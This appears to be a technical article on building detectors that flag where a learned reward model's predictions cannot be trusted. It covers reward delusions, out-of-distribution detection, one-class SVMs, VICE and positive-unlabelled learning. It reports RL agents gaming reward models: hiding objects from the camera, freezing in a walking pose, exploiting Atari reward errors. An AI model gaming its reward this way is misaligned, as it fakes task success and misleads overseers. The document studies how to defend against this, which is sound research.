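# Detecting where a learned reward model can be trusted

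## What a learned reward model is and why it fails away from its training data

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a game-playing program or the controller of a robot arm, improves by trial and error. At each step the agent is in some state (a screen of the game, the layout of objects in front of the arm), takes an action, and receives a number called the reward. It chooses actions using a rule called its policy, which is now usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy to make the total reward as large as possible.

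An Atari game keeps score, so the score can serve as the agent's reward. Most tasks that people care about have no built-in score, and nobody can write down a formula for a well-tidied room. The usual solution is to learn the reward from human judgements. People judge a sample of behaviour, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict those judgements and then supplies a reward for everything the agent does. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) set this out as a research programme in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. The approach is attractive because the user only has to recognise a good outcome, not know how to produce one.

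A reward model scores every situation the agent can reach, but people have judged only a small fraction of them. For the rest, the model still returns a number, and nothing about the number shows that it is a guess. A detector is a function that scores each input by how much to doubt the reward prediction. Detectors are not hard to build, but it is much harder to build one that finds wrong predictions rather than merely unfamiliar inputs.

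Many agents also carry a value predictor. Reward covers a single step, and a step that pays nothing now may open the way to a large payoff later, so the agent learns an estimate of the total future reward from a state or action under a given policy. For an action a in state s, the quantity is

Q(s, a) = the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the current step, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. When the rewards come from a reward model, the value predictor reproduces that model's errors and adds its own.

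### Fitting a reward model to ratings or comparisons

Ratings are the simplest kind of training data for a reward model. Someone assigns a number to each state in a sample, and training searches for the reward function with the smallest total loss over those states. Xu and Denil (2019) formulate the problem this way in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*. The loss can be any measure of the gap between prediction and rating, such as the squared difference.

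People are not very good at giving consistent absolute scores, though. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, asked for comparisons instead: a person watches two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one. To get from choices to rewards they used the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons that works much like the Elo ratings of chess players. Add up the predicted reward over each clip, and call the totals R_A and R_B. Then

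P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

If two clips have the same total reward, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. If one clip's total is one point higher, its chance is about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model to lower the cross-entropy, which for a single comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability the formula gave the clip the person chose. Adding the same constant to every reward does not change the probabilities when the clips are equally long, so the zero point is arbitrary and researchers normalise the output before an agent trains on it. Christiano and colleagues also tried training the reward model to predict each clip's true total reward, using mean squared error. Training on comparisons worked much better on simulated robots, but neither method was consistently better on Atari.

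The feedback covers only a small part of the agent's experience. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) used at most 6,800 comparisons between pairs of 25-step clips in its largest feedback schedule. Those clips contain at most 340,000 steps, less than 1% of the 50 million in a training run.

### What happens where there are no labels

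Both kinds of loss are sums over labelled examples, so two reward functions that agree on those examples have the same loss, however much they differ elsewhere. Which one the network learns depends on its inductive bias, meaning the tendencies that its architecture and training procedure build in. This bias is often helpful, since otherwise reward models would be useless on any new state. But Leike and colleagues point out that modern networks are mostly made of piecewise linear parts, so they tend to extrapolate linearly far from their training data. For extreme inputs, the predicted reward then goes towards plus or minus infinity.

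Reward extrapolation means relying on a reward model's predictions outside the range of its training data. When extrapolation gives a high score to a state whose true reward is low, Xu and Denil call the result a reward delusion. In their experiments, a robot arm dropped the object in a lifting task, but the model kept predicting high reward because the gripper had left the camera's view. In a stacking task, the agent learned to hide all the objects from the camera. A simulated walker struck a walking pose and stood still.

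Errors like these would matter less if the agent ran into them only by chance, but training is a search for high predicted reward. Write e(s) for the prediction error, predicted minus true, at state s. Let ŝ be the state with the highest prediction and s* the state that is truly best. Since the prediction at ŝ is at least as high as the prediction at s*, it follows that

true reward lost = r(s*) − r(ŝ) ≤ e(ŝ) − e(s*)

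An agent that goes to the top-scoring state can lose true reward only if the model overrates that state relative to the best one. Underrating a terrible state does no harm, because the agent still avoids it. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for policy-gradient training, the family of methods that raises the probability of well-rewarded outputs. Errors there have a negligible effect if they are on outputs with low predicted reward or outputs that the initial policy hardly ever produces. A detector therefore has to be good mainly on outputs that have high predicted reward and that the policy can reach.

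The reward model learns from one distribution of behaviour, but the policy changes in response to the model and then produces a different distribution. Statisticians would call this a distribution shift. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of the method as used for language models, concludes that good prediction on the first distribution does not guarantee good prediction on the second.

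Value predictors have a similar problem, and it is worst when the agent learns from a fixed dataset and cannot try new actions. To update the value of one action, the algorithm uses the predicted value of the next action the policy would take. If the dataset contains nothing like that next action, the network's prediction is a guess, and if it is too high, it raises the estimate for the previous step. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how these errors accumulate over successive updates, with no new experience to correct them.

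### The Atari experiment

In the best-known demonstration, Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on nine Atari games without letting them see the score. In most runs, a program replaced the human rater and judged clips by the true game score, so the team could check the learned reward against the real one. The team kept updating the reward model throughout training, using labels on the agent's latest behaviour. They then froze the reward model from the best run of each game and trained a new agent against it from scratch.

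The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents that had trained alongside a changing reward model, even though it started with a finished one, which might have made learning easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In plots of one run from each of these three games, the predicted reward climbs while the game score collapses, as the agent discovers behaviour that the model overrates. Leike and colleagues reprint one of the plots as their example of an agent gaming a reward model.

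The ordinary checks did little to reveal the problem in advance. In Hero, the learned reward tracked the true score well over stretches of 1,000 steps, but that comparison used the behaviour of the original, successful agent. Christiano and colleagues had seen a similar failure earlier, when they gathered all their labels at the start of training. In Pong, their agents sometimes learned to avoid losing points without ever scoring any, and kept up very long rallies.

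Agents in these games exploited some errors that were not simply due to extrapolation. Ibarz and colleagues attribute the exploitation partly to timing, because the learned reward matched the true one only coarsely over short intervals, and some games let an agent exploit a reward that comes at slightly the wrong moment. Such errors can occur well inside the region that the labels cover.

Exploitation persisted only when feedback was frozen. While labels kept coming, a rater could mark down a loophole as soon as the agent began to use it. This works, but a person, or a program that knows the true score, must keep labelling. Leike and colleagues knew of no principled solution to the shift in distribution. As a stopgap, they suggested either widening the training data or detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, those unlike the training data, so that the agent can defer to a human operator.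 They warned that handling such states reliably would require better uncertainty estimates than deep learning could provide in 2018.

### A small example

In this invented example, an agent can stand at any whole-numbered position from 0 to 10. The true reward equals the position from 0 to 5 and is 0 from 6 to 10. Raters have labelled only positions 0 to 4. The fitted model predicts a reward equal to the position, which matches every label.

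| Position | Label? | Predicted reward | True reward | Distance to nearest label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | yes | 0 to 4 | 0 to 4 | 0 |
| 5 | no | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 6 to 9 | no | 6 to 9 | 0 | 2 to 5 |
| 10 | no | 10 | 0 | 6 |

An agent that maximises predicted reward walks to position 10, where the model predicts a reward of 10 but the true reward is 0. This false prediction of high reward is a delusion. The true reward is highest at position 5, where the model's prediction is exactly right even though that position has no label either.

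### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

An input can differ from the training data and still get a correct prediction. The model predicts correctly at positions 0 to 4, which are familiar, and incorrectly at positions 6 to 10, which are unfamiliar. Position 5 is also unfamiliar, but its prediction is correct, so a detector that flags everything new would take away the agent's best option.

In the original example, the model is not wrong at any position familiar from training, but a small change creates such a position. Suppose the true reward at position 3 is 0, but the rater had a poor view and wrote down 3. The model still predicts 3, and because position 3 is in the middle of the training data, no measure of novelty will detect the error. We call this the mislabelled variant.

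Runtime monitors watch a deployed model and discard its unsafe predictions. Researchers who build them have argued for some years about the distinction between unfamiliar inputs and inputs the model gets wrong. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, proposed that a monitor should find inputs outside the model's scope, meaning those the model gets wrong, whether or not they look like the training data. In their experiments, ranking monitors by how well they spot unfamiliar inputs did not identify the best monitor for catching errors. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adds that training sets often contain inputs that the trained classifier gets wrong. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), on vision-based landing, treats out-of-distribution detection as at best a rough proxy for error.

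The substitution also fails for the opposite goal, finding unfamiliar inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that popular detectors instead measure either the model's uncertainty or distance in its internal features, and that neither amounts to being out of distribution.

The link between familiarity and accuracy is an assumption, and careful authors state it as one. *Generative OOD-regularized Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) assumes, to prove its guarantees, that a learned model of the environment gets worse as the density of training data falls. For the reward model, it assumes a single bound on the error over all states and actions. In the 0-to-10 example, the smallest such bound is 10, as large as the highest prediction, so a guarantee that weakens in proportion to the bound would be of very little use.

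A learned reward model can reinforce errors that a policy already made before training. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of several, using rewards from Robometer, a frozen model that scores camera images against a written instruction. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate of opening the wrong drawer also rose, by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's own completion signal raised success and left the wrong-drawer rate about the same. The initial policy already opened the wrong drawer in 14.1% of its runs. Robometer gave these failures a mean score of 0.61, compared with 0.64 for successes and 0.32 for all runs. A detector that treated the initial policy's behaviour as normal would have had no basis for flagging them.

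With language models, it can be harder to tell whether a reward model has failed because it was away from its training data. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives an example in which a reward model had learned to score responses containing apologies highly. The policy apologised more and more, and training collapsed. The reward model learned this preference in its own training, so its training data presumably included apologies, but may not have included responses made up almost entirely of them.

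### Measuring a detector

A detector can raise a false alarm by flagging an accurate prediction, or miss a wrong one by letting it through. Moving the threshold makes one error rarer and the other more common, so researchers often report a number that does not depend on any single threshold, usually the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen wrong prediction a higher score than a randomly chosen accurate one, with ties counting half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

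We can use distance to the nearest label as the detector in the example and count a prediction as bad if it is wrong. The bad positions, 6 to 10, have distances of 2 to 6, and the good ones have distances of 0 or 1. Every bad position has a greater distance than every good one, so the AUROC is 1.

In the mislabelled variant, position 3 joins the bad cases with a distance of 0, so six bad positions and five good ones make 30 pairs. Positions 6 to 10 have the larger distance in all 25 of their pairs. Position 3 ties with positions 0, 1, 2 and 4 and has a smaller distance than position 5. Each tie counts as half, so position 3 adds 2. The AUROC is 27/30, or 0.90, which would look good in a results table. For position 3 alone it is 2/5, or 0.40, which is below the 0.50 expected by chance.

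Luo and colleagues found the same masking in real data. In their case, the AUROC measures how well the reward model itself ranks successes above failures. It was 0.850 over all failures of the initial policy, but only 0.539, barely better than chance, against wrong-drawer failures alone. The overall figure averages the AUROCs for each kind of failure, weighted by how common each kind is, and wrong-drawer runs made up only about a sixth of the failures. The rest were mostly runs that made no progress, which are easy to score low.

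A stricter measure is the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate (FPR at 95% TPR), which is the share of good cases the detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the bad ones. In the original example, it is 0%. In the mislabelled variant, catching 95% of six bad cases means catching all six, including position 3. That requires a threshold so low that the detector flags every position, which makes the FPR 100%, although the same detector had an AUROC of 0.90.

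### From a score to a working detector

The work goes in this order.

1. Choose a score. Distance to the nearest label is one option. Others are the disagreement among several reward models, or the output of a classifier that learns from labelled states as known positives and the agent's own experience as an unlabelled mixture (positive-unlabelled learning).
2. Set a threshold. In the original example any cut between 1 and 2 separates good from bad perfectly, but the labels stop at position 4, and nothing in them shows where the cut should go.
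3. Decide what a flag does. The agent might ask a person, or receive a lower reward, or none. Suppose that a flag sets the reward to zero. With the threshold at 0.5 the detector flags position 5 along with the delusions, and the agent settles at position 4, one point short of the best it could have had. With the threshold at 1.5 it settles at 5.
4. Test the detector on predictions whose true reward is known, and count false alarms and misses separately for each kind of error.
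5. Test it again under optimisation, by training a policy against the reward with the detector in place. McKinney, Duan and colleagues, in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, showed that learned reward models can fail when they train a fresh policy, and a detector faces the same search for weak spots. Put the threshold at 3.5 and it catches three of the five delusions, at positions 8, 9 and 10. The agent moves to position 7, where the model predicts 7 and the true reward is still 0.

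## Training a classifier to mark the states where the reward model is reliable

One way to build a detector is to train a classifier that takes the same input as the reward model and predicts whether the reward model's output is reliable there. An ordinary classifier needs examples of both reliable and unreliable states. The labelled states provide plenty of reliable examples, because the reward model was trained on them and its training error measures how closely it matches their labels. Unreliable examples are scarce. Someone has to judge a state to confirm that the model is wrong there, and that state then usually joins the training data, so the model stops being wrong about it. The designer therefore has known positives and a large store of the agent's experience that nobody has judged, but no confirmed negatives.

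Designers have trained the classifier on positive examples alone, counted all of the agent's experience as negative, or treated that experience as a mix of positives and negatives in unknown proportion.

### Drawing a boundary around the labelled states

A one-class classifier learns from positives only. The best-known version is the one-class support vector machine (SVM), which Schölkopf and colleagues published in 2001. Given labelled states x₁ to xₙ, it solves

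minimise ½‖w‖² + (1/νn) Σ ξᵢ − ρ
subject to w·φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every i

The function φ maps each state to a point in a very high-dimensional space, and the classifier accepts a state x if w·φ(x) is at least ρ. The slack ξᵢ is the amount by which the training state xᵢ falls short of that threshold. In practice nobody computes φ, because the score w·φ(x) is a weighted sum of the similarities k(xᵢ, x) between the new state and the labelled ones, where k is usually the Gaussian kernel, k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²). The width σ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance.

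Support vector data description (SVDD), which Tax and Duin developed at about the same time, looks for the smallest sphere that holds the data:

minimise R² + C Σ ξᵢ
subject to ‖φ(xᵢ) − a‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every i

Here a is the centre of the sphere and R is its radius. With a Gaussian kernel, every φ(x) has length 1, and if C = 1/(νn), the sphere and the one-class SVM accept the same states.

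The parameter ν, between 0 and 1, limits how many training states may fall outside the boundary. If more than νn of them did, lowering ρ by a small amount δ would raise the last term of the objective by δ, but it would also cut the slack of each outlying state by δ, which would lower the objective by more than δ. So the solution could not have been the minimum. With ν = 0.1, therefore, at most a tenth of the training data counts as outliers, as *Reducing Supervisor Burden in DAgger by one class SVM* (Ling, 2019) notes. This caps the false alarms on labelled states but doesn't limit misses, because the calculation uses no known bad states.

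The allowance can also exclude states that matter. If episodes last 1,000 steps and ν is 0.1, the boundary may leave out 100 steps per episode on average. If a task's opening moves take only the first 20 steps and look unlike everything that follows, the boundary could leave out all of them.

In the 0-to-10 example, where the labels stop at position 4, a one-class SVM with a Gaussian kernel flags position 5 whatever the values of σ and ν. On a line, the accepted region never extends past the last labelled point, because the score falls steadily beyond that point and the solution always puts it on or outside the boundary. The SVM therefore flags every delusion from 6 to 10, but it also rules out position 5, the agent's best option. In the mislabelled variant, ν = 0.1 with only five labels allows no outliers, so the SVM accepts the wrongly rated position 3.

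### Using a one-class SVM to decide when a robot asks for help

Robotics researchers have used one-class SVMs for a closely related problem in imitation learning, where a robot learns to copy a human supervisor. In a standard algorithm called DAgger, the robot runs its current policy, the supervisor gives the correct action for every state the robot visited, and the policy is retrained with these labels added to the dataset. Labeling every state is tedious. *On and Off-Policy Deep Imitation Learning for Robotics* (Laskey, 2018) describes a method called SHIV that requests labels only for states it classifies as risky.

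Asking for help whenever the policy network has low confidence would be simpler, but Laskey objects that the confidence estimate comes from the old data, while each new policy takes the robot to states unlike the old ones. The estimate is therefore least reliable where the robot needs it. Density estimation can require an amount of data that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, whereas a one-class SVM only has to find the edge of a region.

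SHIV takes account of known mistakes as well as novelty. It divides the supervisor's examples by whether the current policy reproduces the supervisor's action, and trains a separate one-class SVM on each set. A state is safe only if it falls inside the region of correct examples and outside the region of incorrect ones. This excludes the areas around known mistakes from the familiar region. Laskey set ν to 0.1 for the correct examples and to 0.001 for the incorrect ones, so the excluded areas cover nearly every known mistake. He used the kernel width of the first SVM to set risk sensitivity. A narrow kernel leads to more questions for the supervisor, but a wide one is dangerous if the right action changes sharply between nearby states.

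Laskey tested SHIV on a driving simulator with high-dimensional visual input and on a robot arm that pushes objects aside to reach a target. He reports that his risk measure was better for choosing queries than policy confidence, disagreement within a committee of models, a kernel-based novelty measure, and a one-class SVM without the holes. The last comparison is the most useful here because it isolates what the record of known mistakes adds to novelty. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021), a later method of the same family, also uses both novelty and risk to decide when to call the supervisor, and its experiments measure the number of human interventions as well as task success.

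SHIV was designed for policies, but the same construction would work for a reward model. Labelled states where the model's training error stays high would go into the second set. This would not help in the mislabelled variant, because the model reproduces the rater's mistake at position 3 exactly. Its training error there is zero, so no hole appears.

### Counting the agent's own states as negatives

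A one-class classifier ignores the agent's experience, which is where delusions appear. In *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) proposed VICE, a method that uses all of that experience. The user supplies examples of the finished task, such as photographs of an object at its goal. A classifier learns to separate these from other states, and the logarithm of its success probability is the reward. This classifier is the reward model itself rather than a check on one, but it faces the same shortage of negative examples.

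A baseline classifier trained once on negatives from a random policy and then frozen is soon fooled by some of the states a trained agent reaches, because random behaviour never produced them. VICE instead repeatedly runs the current policy, trains the classifier to separate the user's examples from the states the policy just visited, and updates the policy. States that fool the classifier therefore become negative examples as soon as the agent begins to exploit them. In the Atari experiments, a human rater provided these corrections by continuing to label, whereas VICE needs no human input after the user's initial examples.

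Fu and colleagues compared the two on three simulated tasks, along with an agent that received the true success signal. The numbers are mean final distances to the goal over five trials, so lower is better. The VICE results are for the version whose objective is success at every time step.

| Task | Success examples | Frozen classifier | VICE | True success signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving through a maze, from images | 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
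| Walking a four-legged "ant" to a point | 500 | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Pushing an object, from images | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

On the maze, results varied as much between trials as between methods. On the other two tasks, the frozen classifier failed completely, while VICE did better than the true signal. Fu and colleagues attribute this to VICE's smoother reward, which rises as the agent approaches the goal.

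The trouble begins when the policy gets good. Suppose the classifier trains on equal numbers of labelled states and agent states. At a state s, let p_L(s) be the density of the labelled states and p_A(s) the density of the agent's. The best possible classifier then outputs

D(s) = p_L(s) / (p_L(s) + p_A(s))

An agent whose behaviour matches the examples perfectly gets D = 0.5 everywhere, which is uninformative. A detector for a reward model can even be misleading, because its labelled data usually includes bad behaviour as well as good. Suppose high-reward states make up 10% of the labelled data, and a well-trained agent spends 60% of its time in them, with the same distribution across those states. Then D = 0.1/(0.1 + 0.6), or about 0.14, in those states. A detector with its cut at 0.5 would flag the best states as unreliable because the agent visits them often.

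VICE partly addresses this. Its classifier has the fixed form D = p_θ/(p_θ + π), where π is the current policy's probability of taking the action. Since π is known, the network only has to learn p_θ, which can stay informative even when D is 0.5 everywhere. This holds at convergence and with enough examples. With few examples, a flexible network can memorise them and reject everything else.

Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, ran into this on a real robot arm. They adapted VICE to draw its negatives from the replay buffer, the store of past experience the agent learns from, and gave it only 80 success images per task. Over ten test runs, the robot draped a cloth over a box every time and shelved a book in 60% of attempts, but it never pushed a mug onto a coaster. When the robot could also ask a person whether a state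 was a success, it succeeded in 100% of attempts on all three tasks, asking 25 to 75 questions per training run.

The choice of which states to ask about matters for any detector. A common rule is to ask about the states where the classifier is least certain. Singh and colleagues found that this worked poorly, so they asked about the unlabelled state with the highest predicted success instead. The errors that a policy exploits are overestimates, so they occur among the states with the highest scores. The answers also add good outcomes that the agent found itself, which the labelled set lacks. But a confirmed success also stays in the replay buffer, so the classifier can still train on the same state as a negative example.

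This method remains in use. *SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024) presents software for training real robots that offers VICE as one source of reward. The paper describes VICE as adding every state the policy visits to the classifier's training set with a negative label.

### Treating the agent's states as an unlabelled mixture

Xu and Denil argued in 2019 that it is a mistake to label the agent's experience as negative, because an improving agent visits both reliable and unreliable states, and nobody knows which are which. They instead used positive-unlabelled (PU) learning, an established branch of statistics designed for such mixed data, and called their method Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning (PURL).

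PU learning works because averages over the negatives can be recovered without seeing a single certified negative. Let η be the share of reliable states in the agent's experience, known as the class prior. The derivation needs four average losses:

- R_P⁺ is the loss on labelled states when the target answer is "reliable".
- R_P⁻ is the loss on the same labelled states when the target is "unreliable".
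- R_U⁻ is the loss on the agent's states when the target is "unreliable" for all of them.
- R_N⁻ is the loss on the truly unreliable states when the target is "unreliable".

The quantity to minimise, called the risk, is the average loss on a state drawn from the agent's experience:

R = η R_P⁺ + (1 − η) R_N⁻

Nobody can measure R_N⁻ directly. But the agent's states are a blend of reliable and unreliable ones in the proportions η and 1 − η, so their average loss is the same blend:

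R_U⁻ = η R_P⁻ + (1 − η) R_N⁻

Rearranging gives (1 − η) R_N⁻ = R_U⁻ − η R_P⁻, and both terms on the right are measurable. Substituting this into the risk gives

R_PU = η R_P⁺ + R_U⁻ − η R_P⁻

The classifier's loss counts all the agent's states as negative examples, then subtracts the penalty this wrongly adds for the reliable ones.

With a simple classifier, this estimate is right on average. A deep network can score the labelled states with ever greater confidence, which increases the subtracted term R_P⁻ and lowers the estimated risk without improving the classifier. Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017) demonstrated this in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator* by training a network to separate even handwritten digits from odd ones, using 100 labelled even digits and 59,900 unlabelled digits. The estimated risk on the training data fell below zero, while the error on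 new digits got worse.

Their remedy rests on the fact that (1 − η) R_N⁻ is an average of losses and so cannot be negative. If its estimate is negative, the estimate is wrong. They clip it at zero, and Xu and Denil use the same formula with a small tolerance β, because an estimate from one batch of data is noisy:

R̃_PU = η R_P⁺ + max(−β, R_U⁻ − η R_P⁻)

Suppose η = 0.5, R_P⁺ = 0.1, R_P⁻ = 2.0 and R_U⁻ = 0.7. The estimated loss on the negatives is then 0.7 − 0.5 × 2.0 = −0.3, which is impossible. The unclipped risk is 0.5 × 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.25, and training would keep lowering it. With β = 0, the clip replaces −0.3 with 0, so the clipped risk is 0.05.

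When the estimate of R_U⁻ − η R_P⁻ for a batch is below −β, the training algorithm of Kiryo and colleagues takes a step in the opposite direction to raise it. In a reliability detector, this step makes the classifier accept more of the agent's states or become less sure of the labelled ones. With clipping, the error on new digits in the digit experiment no longer rose, and it ended lower than with ordinary training on 100 positives and 50 true negatives. Clipping makes the estimate slightly too high on average, but for a fixed classifier this bias shrinks exponentially as the amount of data grows.

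Xu and Denil train PURL's detector with the reward model's training states as positives and the replay buffer as the unlabelled mixture. The reward model is trained separately, and its prediction counts only where the detector's output is above 0.5. The formula above and the algorithm of Kiryo and colleagues are a safer basis for an implementation than the PURL paper's pseudocode and its written-out loss for imitation learning. The pseudocode appears to give the same update whether or not the estimate is below the floor, and the loss appears to swap the expert's and agent's terms.

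### What the PU loss can and cannot tell apart

The blending step uses R_P⁻, measured on labelled states, as the loss on the reliable states in the agent's experience. This is correct only under the strong, implicit assumption that the reliable states the agent visits are distributed like the labelled ones. In reward learning, the states of most interest are unlabelled ones where the reward model is still accurate, and these violate the assumption.

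In the 0-to-10 example, suppose the agent visits all eleven positions equally often. The reward model is right at six of them, 0 to 5, so η = 6/11. The classifier's loss is 1 for each wrong answer and 0 for each right one. Any classifier that accepts all the labelled positions then has R_P⁺ = 0 and R_P⁻ = 1, and its R_U⁻ is the share of the agent's states that it accepts.

| Positions the classifier accepts | R_U⁻ | R_U⁻ − η R_P⁻ | Clipped risk |
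|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 5/11 | −1/11 | 0 |
| 0 to 5 (correct) | 6/11 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 to 4, and 10 | 6/11 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 to 10 | 11/11 | 5/11 | 5/11 |

The clipped risk is zero for the correct classifier, for one that rejects the agent's best option, and for one that accepts the worst delusion. Minimising it rules out accepting everything, but within the budget set by η, the risk is the same whether the classifier accepts position 5 or position 10. Xu and Denil acknowledge that the loss only encourages some proportion of the unlabelled data to count as positive, and that which data count depends on the network's inductive bias. A typical network would probably accept position 5 before position 10 because 5 is closer to the labels, so to that extent the detector still relies on familiarity.

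PU specialists have found other weaknesses in the loss. *Collective Loss Function for Positive and Unlabeled Learning* (2020) argues that minimising these risk estimates penalises negatives too little. A reward detector with this flaw would mark some delusions as reliable. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) tries to adapt the same estimator to data where one class is rare and some unlabelled positives are hard to tell from negatives. Both conditions are likely in an agent's replay buffer.

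### The robot experiments

Xu and Denil tested PURL on three simulated tasks: making a two-legged walker move forward, lifting a banana-shaped object with a robot arm, and stacking a red cube on a blue one with the same arm. The reward models and detectors received only camera images, while the policies received precise positions and joint readings so that differences between methods would come from the reward rather than from the policy's difficulty learning from images.

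The labels were the simulator's true rewards, not human ratings. They covered 50 recorded trajectories for the walker, 50 for lifting and 200 for stacking. At 1,000 steps per walker episode and 400 per arm episode, that is about 50,000, 20,000 and 80,000 states. The trajectories came from an agent trained on the true reward and recorded at every stage, from random movement to expert performance. Because the labelled data already included expert behaviour, a detector that rejected everything unlike it would have hindered the agent little in these tasks. The same detector would be a serious hindrance in a task where the agent has to do better than anything the raters have seen.

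They compared five ways of supplying the reward, with five trials of each:

- the reward model alone
- the lowest prediction from an ensemble of reward models
- the reward model with a detector that treats the agent's states as negatives
- the reward model with an unclipped PU detector
- the reward model with the clipped PU detector

On the walker, the agent performed competitively with any of the three detectors. With the plain reward model, it stopped improving early. With the ensemble, it did better at first and then got worse, which Xu and Denil attribute to the agent reaching states where none of the ensemble's models could predict reliably.

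On lifting, only the clipped PU detector came close to the performance of an agent trained on the true reward, and the other methods all finished at about the same lower level. On stacking, the detector that used agent states as negatives did about as well as the clipped PU detector early on, then stalled and got worse, while the clipped version went on to reach optimal performance. We would expect this if labeling agent states as negatives does little harm while the agent is incompetent and more harm as it improves.

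The errors in predicted reward on the lifting task support the same conclusion. The plain reward model overestimated the reward. Adding the detector with negative labels caused a large underestimate instead and did not improve the policy. The clipped PU detector with η = 0.5 had the smallest error.

The paper also applies PU learning to imitation and compares it with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a classifier to separate an expert's demonstrations from the agent's behaviour and rewards the agent when the classifier mistakes its behaviour for the expert's. In direct tests of the classifiers on lifting, the GAIL classifier kept accepting the demonstrations it had trained on but accepted fewer and fewer held-out ones. The clipped PU classifier accepted essentially all the held-out demonstrations throughout, and both classifiers rejected nearly all of a set of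 recorded failures. The PU loss therefore prevented the memorising that spoils the negative-label approach. However, these results show how well the classifiers separate success from failure, not how well they would separate accurate reward predictions from inaccurate ones.

### How the detector responded to known exploits

Xu and Denil also show the reward that PURL would have given in the three reward delusions described earlier, one per task. In stacking, PURL cut the reward soon after the agent hid the objects. In lifting, it cut the reward as soon as the gripper left the picture, before the frame in which the arm has dropped the object. If the arm still held the object then, a high reward may have been correct. The detector seems to have reacted to the strange view rather than the failure, although here the strange view was a good warning.

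The walker result is harder to explain by novelty. PURL reduced the reward to zero once the agent stopped moving, but if the detector sees one image at a time, a frozen walking pose should look much like a frame from a real walk. The agent may have spent so long in a single pose that rejecting that pose lowered the PU loss.

The best evidence that PURL does more than spot unfamiliar inputs comes from a further test on the lifting task. Xu and Denil changed the shape of the spare objects on the table from 5 cm cubes in the labelled data to 4 × 4 × 8 cm blocks in the agent's environment. The shapes are irrelevant to the task, but they let a classifier tell every agent state from every labelled state, so a pure novelty detector could flag every agent state. With PURL, the agent stayed close to optimal and did better than with a detector that used negative labels.

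The loss explains this result. If the classifier rejected every agent state because of the new blocks, R_U⁻ would be near zero and the clipped term would hit its floor. Training would then push the classifier to accept some of those states again. Since all the agent's states contain the new blocks, the classifier must distinguish between them using other features. But this result comes from one change of scenery in one task, and the reward predictions were still good enough to learn from after the change.

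### Choosing the class prior

Everything above depends on η. Xu and Denil searched over values and chose 0.5 for the walker and for lifting, and 0.7 for stacking. In the imitation version of lifting, a low η made the classifier label every trajectory a failure, and a high η made it label every trajectory a success. In a simulator, a researcher can score each candidate value by the true reward the agent ends up with, but a user who needs a learned reward model has no true reward to use for this.

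The right value of η also changes during training. Kiryo and colleagues assume a known prior and a fixed pool of unlabelled data, but the replay buffer changes as the agent learns. Xu and Denil expect the true η to rise as the policy improves, and they acknowledge that holding it constant is not strictly correct.

The 0-to-10 example shows how a fixed prior can go wrong. Suppose the agent has learned to spend 80% of its time at position 5, its best option, and 2% at each of the other ten positions. The reward model is now right for 90% of the agent's visits, but η is still set to 0.5. A classifier that accepts positions 0 to 5 has a clipped risk of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. One that also rejects position 5 has a clipped risk of zero, because 0.1 − 0.5 is negative, so training favours rejecting the agent's best position.

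Now suppose that the agent spends 80% of its time at position 10, the delusion. Accepting position 10 along with the labelled positions again gives a risk of 0.4, and rejecting it gives zero. The detector is right to reject position 10 this time, but the calculation is the same as before. With η fixed at 0.5, the loss favours flagging any unlabelled state that the agent visits most of the time, whether or not the reward there is accurate.

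Xu and Denil suggest keeping a running estimate of η or raising it on a schedule. Using a fixed value may have affected some of their own results. In the imitation experiment, where η was fixed at 0.5, the share of agent states that the PU classifier accepted rose during training and levelled off near that value. They take this as a sign that the classifier is correct, but the loss penalises a classifier for accepting much more than a share η of the agent's states, so a similar plateau could appear even if the true share were higher.

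Xu and Denil evaluate the reliability detector by policy performance and, on lifting, by the error in predicted reward. They don't report rates of false alarms and misses, so we can't tell how many accurate predictions PURL suppressed while training a good policy. Measuring those rates would require true rewards for a sample of the agent's states, which a simulator or, with some effort, a person could provide. The same judgements would supply the certified negatives that were missing at the start. Xu and Denil derive a version of the risk that uses these negatives alongside the positives and the unlabelled states, and suggest it as an idea for future work.

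## Scoring how unlike the training data an input is

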